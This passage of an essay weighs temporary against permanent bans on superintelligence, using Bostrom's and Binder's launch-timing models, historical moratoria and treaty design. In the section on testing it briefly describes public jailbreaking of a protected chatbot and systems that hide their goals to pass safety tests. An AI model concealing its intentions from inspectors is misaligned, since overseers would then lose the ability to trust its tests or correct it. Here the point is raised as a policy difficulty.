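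Barnett's best point concerns the third assumption, since cultural and biological drift could make the eventual civilisation less valuable to us. He argues that if human values are as fragile as many people who fear AI believe, things other than AI could also ruin them. If this drift removed just 1 per cent of the future's value over ten thousand years, the loss would still be 5,000 times as large as the loss from receding galaxies. But a permanent ban would give people at least as much time to drift, so the objection supports keeping any ban short rather than making it permanent.

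His remaining objection is that existing people aren't replaceable. Bostrom has since written a paper from their point of view.

### What people alive now stand to lose

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. Everyone alive today will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously, and he thinks superintelligence could bring that improvement.

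His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person today has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries people of that age have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, so if their risk never rose they would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

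(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97 per cent.

More generally, let m0 be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m1 the risk after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 measure the quality of life in each case. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on how much extra life people would get and how much they care about its distant years. The table's last two rows add a 3 per cent discount rate, which Bostrom uses in many of his later models.

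| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk of death worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good as life now | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good as life now | 67% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good, discounted at 3% a year | 72% |

On this view, a temporary ban can do as much harm as a permanent one. After about 120 years, practically everyone now alive would be dead, so the remaining 9,880 years of a 10,000-year ban would do them no further harm. Children born during the ban hardly change this, since most of them would never have existed without it.

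However, later generations could do the same calculation for themselves. If ageing still killed them, each would see a good chance of living far longer by lifting the ban. For the ban to last ten thousand years, some 400 generations would have to turn down that chance.

### How long should people alive now be willing to wait?

People can also launch later, when researchers have made superintelligence safer. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at r0 and falls at a rate g. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the wait that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is

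t = (1/g) × ln[r0 (m0 + g) / (m0 − m1)],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. The formula gives the following delays.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
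| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Most of the waits are short, either because researchers make fast progress and soon finish the safety work, or because progress is so slow that many people die while waiting for a small gain in safety. The waits are longest when the danger is very high and progress is slow but still worthwhile.

The one case in which existing people should never launch is when the risk is above 97 per cent and never falls, because they then do better to live out their remaining 40 years. If the risk starts that high and falls extremely slowly, the formula gives a launch date after they are all dead, which for them is the same as never.

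Bostrom finds that discounting usually lengthens the best wait only moderately, but in some cases by a great deal. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting about 29 years. Launching after that wait gains only about half a year of discounted life over never launching. Aversion to risk matters less. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If we treat the 40 and 1,400 years as certain, his middle estimate of this aversion lowers the 97 per cent threshold to about 93 per cent.

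In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a system capable of AGI to study. They might make very rapid progress for weeks or months, and fast progress for another year or so, before the easier problems run out. The best plan is then often to build such a system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before fully releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on building such a system would also keep researchers from reaching the stage when he expects them to learn the most.

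He also considers what people should do if they don't know how dangerous the system is. In this version, the initial risk could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth. A riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is usually to launch within a year or two, but to wait longer if the system keeps failing. A permanent ban would stay in place whatever the tests found.

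The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone old or seriously ill may not live through even a short pause, and someone poor or miserable has less to lose. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. Bostrom therefore argues that a society giving extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than his other models suggest.

### What the calculation leaves out

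Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He sets aside what he calls arcane questions, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says the models alone don't support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and an attempt to delay it could backfire. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth knowing.

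The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, calls these limits a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the recommendation. He is appalled that in some of Bostrom's cases people should launch immediately even with a 95 per cent risk of disaster. He also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1 per cent risk of death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

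Existing people can care about humanity's survival, and a few readers of the paper made this point too. Suppose the average person cares about it as much as about k extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk is then

1,360 / (1,400 + k).

This is about 49 per cent if k is 1,400 and about 12 per cent if k is 10,000. The answer near 97 per cent therefore applies only to people who care about little beyond their own lives. Bostrom replied to his readers that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. That may be true, but spending less on future people does not mean being indifferent to whether there are any.

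Häggström's other complaint is about consent. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. The demand for consent also applies to a permanent ban, because some of the people it leaves to die of cancer or dementia would have chosen to take the risk.

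Another reader pointed out that a failed launch might have a worse result than killing everyone, such as giving a few powerful people permanent control over the rest. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years of life as bad as a success would be good, the 97 per cent threshold would drop to about 88 per cent. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would raise the acceptable risk.

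Another objection was that biotechnology might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify longer waits, and says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon cut the rate of ageing by 90 per cent. A ban that allowed such research would harm existing people much less than one that held it back. But even if everyone could expect to live 1,400 years, fewer than one in a thousand would live another 10,000 years, so a ban of that length would still be permanent for nearly all of them.

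### When is the best moment to launch?

On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is that other dangers could destroy humanity first. If their combined risk is only 0.1 per cent a century, the chance of this happening within ten thousand years is about 10 per cent. That is an expected loss nearly 50,000 times as large as the loss from galaxies receding out of reach in that time. So the question is how to weigh the safety gained by delaying superintelligence against the danger from other sources during the delay.

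Let r be the risk of disaster at launch, which starts at r0 and falls at a rate g, and let h be the yearly rate at which other dangers might destroy humanity. If people launch after t years, the chance that everything goes well is

exp(−ht) × (1 − r), where r = r0 × exp(−gt).

Waiting slightly longer improves the odds of a safe launch in proportion to g × r. But people may not survive to make that launch, which costs them h × (1 − r). They should wait as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when the two are equal:

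r / (1 − r) = h / g.

Solving for time gives

t = (1/g) × ln[r0 (g + h) / h].

Suppose the risk from launching transformative AI starts at 50 per cent and falls each year by 1 per cent of its current value, while other dangers have a 0.01 per cent chance of killing everyone each year. The best time to launch is then about 390 years from now, when the launch risk has fallen to 1 per cent. The overall chance of success is 95 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for launching today. By this measure, a ban lasting ten thousand years would be worse than no ban, because some other danger would probably kill everyone first, reducing the chance of success to 37 per cent.

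Binder had reached the same balance in 2021. In his model, people should wait until the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. In his main example, the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The ratio of h to g is again one to a hundred, so people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If the risk started at 50 per cent, that would take only 39 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

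He also noted that governments and companies may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. If a government thought it had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, and the launch risk was falling by 10 per cent a year, it would be willing to launch at a risk of 9 per cent. Better safety methods could then make the world less safe, because cutting the risk from 15 to 8 per cent might persuade that government to launch when humanity would do better to wait for 1 per cent.

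Much of the disagreement between the two moral views is over the value of h. On the impersonal view, h is the yearly chance that humanity ends, which might be 0.01 per cent. For existing people, it is their own yearly chance of dying, which is 2.5 per cent in Bostrom's model. If the launch risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the lower rate implies a wait of 390 years and the higher rate implies no wait.

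A compromise between these views can't simply choose a date in between. A launch in 200 years would come too late for practically everyone now alive, yet it would still precede the best date for humanity by about twice as long as many generations can plan for. Once a ban has lasted 120 years, waiting longer does no further harm to people alive today, so anyone willing to wait longer than that might as well wait for the date that is best for humanity.

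### What if safety hardly improves?

Nobody knows g, and a strict ban on AI research might push it close to zero. The other numbers in this table are the same as in the example, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and a risk from other dangers of 0.01 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait for humanity | Risk at launch | Chance of success | Best wait for people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
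| 10% | 62 years | 0.1% | 99% | 9 years |
| 1% | 390 years | 1% | 95% | None |
| 0.1% | 1,700 years | 9% | 77% | None |
| 0.05% | 2,200 years | 17% | 67% | None |
| 0.02% | 2,000 years | 33% | 54% | None |
| 0.01% or less | None | 50% | 50% | None |

As safety progress slows, the best wait first gets longer and then drops to zero. With these numbers, it never exceeds about 2,300 years. If safety improves more slowly than about 0.01 per cent a year, humanity does better to launch at once, because waiting adds more danger than it removes.

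However dangerous superintelligence is at the start, the best wait is always shorter than 1/h, the average time until another danger destroys humanity. If the non-AI risk stays at the 7.4 per cent a century implied by Ord's estimates, this limit is about 1,300 years. For a wait of ten thousand years to be best, the other dangers must stay below 1 per cent a century. If they total only 0.1 per cent a century, and the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls each year by 0.01 per cent of its current level, the best wait is about 17,000 years.

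All this assumes that a ban holds until people choose to end it. In the earlier example, a ban lapses every 220 years, and each lapse carries a 1 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence. These lapses raise the annual risk of waiting by at most 0.0045 percentage points, which shortens the best wait from 390 years to about 355. If the chance per lapse is 10 per cent, the best wait falls to about 225 years. Supporters of a less reliable ban should therefore plan to replace it sooner with a deliberate launch.

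### When does never launching win?

If other dangers strike at a constant rate, never launching is the worst policy in this model, because something will eventually kill everyone. As Binder observed, even a poor gamble on superintelligence is then better than none. A permanent ban can be better than launching only if the other dangers fade away and a future without superintelligence is good enough.

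In the earlier example where the non-AI risk halves every century, humanity has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving that risk indefinitely. If the risk from launching superintelligence stays at 50 per cent forever, never launching is better for anyone who thinks a future without it would be at least 58 per cent as good as a future with it. Someone who cares mainly about the quality of ordinary human life might well think so, but someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people would not.

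But if the launch risk falls even slowly, the case for never launching becomes much weaker. If the risk fell by 0.1 per cent of its value each year, it would drop from 50 per cent to about 2.5 per cent after 3,000 years, when the other dangers would be almost gone. A permanent ban would then be better only for people who thought a future without superintelligence was at least 97.5 per cent as good as one with a safe superintelligence. Most of them presumably never wanted a superintelligence, however safe it was.

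## Can a ban be designed to end?

If the danger of launching superintelligence falls even slowly, most people have reason to prefer a ban that eventually ends to one that never does. But someone must then decide when the danger has fallen far enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

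### Scientific consensus and public support

The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes ending the ban depend on scientific consensus and public support, but it doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support would be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are more specific in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to Finke, they would look for consensus that methods of aligning a superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor.

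Governments could appoint a council of experts and ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the ban. Finke expects this to cause trouble, because a government might care more about unemployment than the council does, or be more willing to take risks, and would then resent having given up the decision. Instead, the council could publish a list of unsolved problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and recommend ending the ban when researchers had solved them. One problem might be to prove mathematically that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, and another might be to explain completely the concepts a system uses to reach its answers. Finke doesn't think solving any one of these would be enough.

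Tests have their own problems. In one experiment that Finke describes, people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a protected chatbot give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Engineers would also need about 300 independent launches without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent would end in one. They can test cars by crashing them, but the first disaster with a superintelligence might kill everyone. They would have to test weaker systems instead and assume that the results apply to a superintelligence, and a system that hid its intentions could pass every test.

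Some people will try to manipulate the test, whatever it is. Companies would work to satisfy its wording whether or not their systems were safe, and opponents of AI could stage accidents to keep the ban in force. Public support might not follow the evidence. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who predicts that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research.

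People could still meet this condition if "broad" agreement allows some dissent, as it does in climate science. They could never meet it if every expert had to agree, because someone will probably always share Yampolskiy's view that nobody can control a superintelligence.

### More intelligent researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather wait for better scientists. They think present-day science relies too much on trial and error to handle a problem where the first error may be fatal. If Anyone Builds It describes hypothetical people so intelligent that they would expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget only if it really would, and would not accept a mistaken theory just because everyone around them believed it.

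Biotechnology is a long way from producing such people. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, and nearly all have tiny effects. Companies already offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence for parents who use in vitro fertilisation. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that the best of ten embryos would score only about 2.5 IQ points above the average of the ten. If every generation made this choice and the gains added up, a rise of 60 points would take 24 generations, or about 600 years. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that the gain could reach about 11.5 points once scientists understood the relevant genes well. At that rate, 60 points would take about 130 years.

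Scientists might raise intelligence faster by breeding several generations in the laboratory. They have turned mouse skin cells into eggs that grew into healthy pups, and if they could do this with human cells, each generation might take months instead of decades. Nobody has yet produced a healthy human embryo this way. Gene editing is another possibility. Doctors already treat sickle-cell disease by editing one site in a patient's blood cells, but a large rise in intelligence would probably require changes to hundreds of sites, either in embryos or throughout an adult brain. Even after a breakthrough, the first enhanced children would need about 25 years to grow up and train.

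The other obstacle is legal, because more than seventy countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court sent him to prison. Barnett lists such prohibitions among the bans that may never end, and Alexander thinks genetic enhancement is even easier to ban than AI. So ending an AI ban this way may require governments to lift these prohibitions, which many people support for moral reasons.

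If governments did allow it, a few centuries would probably be enough, and a ban of that length is far more achievable than one of ten thousand years. It is less clear who would then decide to resume. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It has no plan for this, on the grounds that states can agree to stop without agreeing on what comes later. Ordinary voters would presumably have to accept the judgement of people much cleverer than themselves, a milder version of the problem of trusting a superintelligence.

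### The long reflection

Ord would have humanity wait until it is wiser, rather than more intelligent. In *The Precipice*, he proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then spend a long time working out which kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He and MacAskill call this period the long reflection.

The evidence here would be moral argument, and everyone could take part. Philosophers have argued about the good life for some 2,400 years without agreeing, so a ban that lasted until they did might never end. Ord thinks people need only be confident about the broad shape of a good future before they take each irreversible step. Humanity might be able to meet that condition, though he doesn't say who would announce that it had.

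Hanson has worried that people who halted change until they had settled their values would never make enough progress to lift the halt. The long reflection could also go wrong if values drifted, because later people would answer the question by standards the founders might reject. And agreement about what people want from a superintelligence wouldn't show that a particular machine would provide it. The reflection could therefore be one condition for ending a ban, but people would also need separate evidence of safety.

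### Rules that outlast the ban

David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) proposes relaxing prohibitions gradually rather than all at once. Regulators would sort future AI models into those they forbid, those that need approval and those that anyone may use. Each prohibition would last indefinitely, but regulators would relax the rules for one type of system at a time, as safety experts came to agree about it. The agency would remain and keep its power to refuse approval. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* also relies on experts, but to start a pause, which AI safety institutes would trigger when they judged the risks unacceptable.

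This plan has a big advantage over an all-or-nothing choice, because experience with a weaker system can inform the decision about the next one. Manheim admits that it is unclear how developers would show a system is safe. For medical software, they could probably use ordinary trials. For superintelligence, they would face the same difficulty as everyone else, so Manheim's rules could allow most AI and still prohibit superintelligence forever.

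Regulators may also refuse too much. Officials get blamed for accidents they allow, but seldom for benefits they prevent. Alexander points to drug approval, where he thinks excessive caution has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He adds that someone who expects AI to destroy the world might happily accept that much obstruction.

### How temporary bans harden

In 2023 Barnett put the chance of an indefinite ban at between 10 and 50 per cent. He defined such a ban as legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable end date and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. Restrictions that ended up delaying it by twenty years would qualify, so we can infer little from his estimate about the chance of a permanent ban.

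He saw three ways it might happen. Governments could pass an indefinite ban because they fear AI as they fear human cloning. They could adopt a temporary ban and keep extending it. Or they could allow AI in principle but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. American law permits new nuclear power stations, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Alexander doubts that governments would tolerate a ban that interfered with people's laptops, but he notes that California has come close to banning new houses without becoming a police state.

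Barnett also thinks that a temporary ban could become harder to lift the longer it lasts. If a ban stops AI training but chips keep getting 49 per cent better value each year, a dollar will buy about 54 times as much computation after ten years. The first companies to resume training could then make a sudden and dangerous leap. That would give governments a reason to wait longer, and the potential leap would keep growing while they waited. A ban that also stopped progress in chips would mostly avoid this problem.

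Bostrom warned in 2026 that a brief moratorium might harden into a "de facto permaban", or that governments might extend it indefinitely without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. This could happen even if they are rational, because healthy middle-aged people may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then another group of healthy middle-aged people will be in charge.

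Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent such endless delay, because somebody would go ahead. A pause by one leading company ends when its rivals catch up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a popular movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced worldwide prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, since it leaves no place where development continues. This is awkward for supporters of a conditional ban, because the features that would keep the ban from collapsing early would also help it stay in place after it is no longer needed.

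### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett sorts past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. Five of the best-known cases show that both outcomes are common.

| What people halted | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | July 1974 | Scientists agreed in February 1975 to resume most of them under safety rules |
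| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests | November 1958 | The halt collapsed in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, and no country has held one since 1980 |
| Cloning to produce a baby, in California | January 1998, for five years | The state made the ban permanent in 2002 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, which can make certain viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | The government lifted the halt in December 2017. President Trump ordered a new one in May 2025 |
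| Operation of Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | March 2011, for three months | Parliament voted that summer to abandon nuclear power. The last reactors closed in April 2023 |

The two halts on biological research ended because the people who imposed them had a specific job to do and finished it. The DNA researchers stopped while they worked out how to contain their experiments, and officials stopped funding work on viruses while they designed a system of review. Biologists also wanted to resume and had enough influence to press for it. The DNA researchers could begin with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and regulators relaxed the rules over the following years as no harm appeared.

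Cloning was different because many people objected to more than the danger of early attempts. They thought it wrong to copy a person, and safer methods wouldn't change their minds. In Germany, Chancellor Merkel's three-month halt in response to the Fukushima accident gave an opportunity to a much older movement against nuclear power. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out the reactors, and Merkel's government had postponed their closure only a few months before the accident.

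Substitutes also made these bans easier to keep, because people had to give up less. The nuclear powers could keep testing underground, Germany could get its electricity from other sources, and couples who wanted children had alternatives to cloning. The first halt to nuclear tests, which also covered underground tests, lasted less than three years. Within two months of its end, the Soviet Union had set off the most powerful bomb in history.

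In some ways AI resembles the research that resumed, and in others the activities that stayed banned. Powerful companies want to build it, and nothing else offers the same wealth or military strength, so there would be strong pressure to lift a ban. Better science could satisfy people who object only to the danger, but not those who share Stop AI's other objections. A ban on superintelligence that left people with useful AI tools would be easier to live with, and so more likely to last. Five cases are too few to estimate the odds of any of this, and the oldest ban has lasted only about sixty years.

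Manheim doubts Barnett's account of hardening. Alexander quotes Manheim's view that governments wouldn't keep a policy indefinitely after everyone had agreed it was irrelevant. That seems right, but the German case suggests people may never agree. Parliament closed the reactors even though many engineers thought they were safe enough to run.

### What if nobody can prove safety?

Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary ban by default, because he sees no way to prove that an AI system is safe. The main fear is that a system will conceal its goals, even from people who inspect it closely. He doubts that companies could provide such a proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a breakthrough in reading the internal workings of AI. A ban that required one could be permanent in practice, even if the people who wrote it wanted it to end.

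Later generations could at least learn from their failures. Suppose that people think there is a chance u that nobody can ever meet the condition for ending the ban. If it is possible, they have a chance c of meeting it each year. After T years without success, the probability that it is impossible has risen to

u / [u + (1 − u) × exp(−cT)].

With u at 20 per cent and c at 1 per cent a year, this probability reaches 40 per cent after a century, 83 per cent after three centuries and 97 per cent after five. By then, people would have good reason to believe their conditional ban was really permanent, and would have to choose between keeping it and changing the condition.

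A well-written ban would specify in advance which they should do. It could require the risk to be below a stated level that depends on how fast the risk is falling. Requiring proof instead would not take that speed into account. In the last section's example, the best risk to accept rose from 1 to 9 per cent when safety improved ten times more slowly.

But a flexible standard is easier to abuse. Anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would have an incentive to claim that safety research had stalled and that a 9 per cent risk was the best anyone could hope for. Experts would also disagree about whether the risk was 9 per cent or 90. Someone who thinks people in the future will often mistake dangerous systems for safe ones may therefore prefer a fixed standard, even if nobody ever meets it.

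### Expiry dates, renewal votes and review conferences

Since nobody can be sure of writing the right condition for ending a ban today, a treaty can instead make governments reconsider the ban at set times. An expiry date ends the ban unless governments act to extend it. A scheduled renewal vote also lets the ban end by default, but guarantees that governments will consider an extension. A review conference brings them together regularly too, but the ban continues if they do nothing.

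A treaty's written duration has been a poor predictor of how long it lasts. Most of the treaties in this table come from Finke's survey, and *If Anyone Builds It* describes the one on intermediate-range missiles.

| Treaty | Written duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a member gave two years' notice | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
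| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then a conference on its future | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Still in force. No member has left, though the Soviet Union broke it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | The United States left in 2019 |
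| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Extended once. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has now expired |

The non-proliferation treaty is the best evidence that an expiry date can help a ban last. Governments that weren't ready for a permanent commitment in 1968 could sign up for 25 years, and by the end most of them valued the treaty enough to keep it. But the treaty is also a warning that an expiry date may not bring a ban to an end, because at their one scheduled chance to reconsider, its members extended it indefinitely.

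Expiry dates create problems too. Finke points out that if companies expected a ban to lapse, they would spend its last years preparing to race ahead. Interested parties would also know when to apply pressure. Review conferences avoid these problems, but their delegates may be too cautious to prevent a ban from becoming permanent by accident. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* provides for a conference at least every year, and the *If Anyone Builds It* draft also includes conferences, but their main purpose in both is to check that the treaty is working. Neither draft requires delegates to consider whether the treaty is still needed.

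Voting rules may matter more than the timetable. Suppose a ban has 50 members, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to lift it once it has outlived its purpose. If all of them must agree, the chance of lifting it is only about 0.5 per cent. Requiring unanimity to renew a ban creates the opposite risk, that it will lapse while it is still needed. Even if each member were 99 per cent likely to support renewal, the ban would have only a 61 per cent chance of surviving the vote. With a two-thirds majority rule, the members would almost certainly make the right choice in both cases. Real governments influence one another, so the differences would be smaller, but a single veto could still keep an outdated ban in place or end one that was still needed.

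The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty softens its unanimity rule in two ways. An amendment recommended by the executive council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, so indifferent governments don't have to act. The council can also change technical limits by majority vote, so it could gradually loosen some restrictions, but it couldn't end the ban.

Finke recommends almost the reverse. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI training. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to complete. These terms might persuade cautious governments to sign, but they would also let a ban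 end because diplomats had failed to agree, even if superintelligence was still as dangerous.

A better compromise would probably keep the ban in force by default but require a vote every ten or twenty years on whether to relax it. Two-thirds of the members could then raise the limits one step at a time and lower them again if something went wrong. The experts who advised them should not work for the agency that enforces the ban, since its staff would have their jobs to protect. Lowering the limits would no longer help once a system was too powerful to switch off, so the members might reasonably require a larger majority and much stronger evidence before taking the step that could allow such a system.
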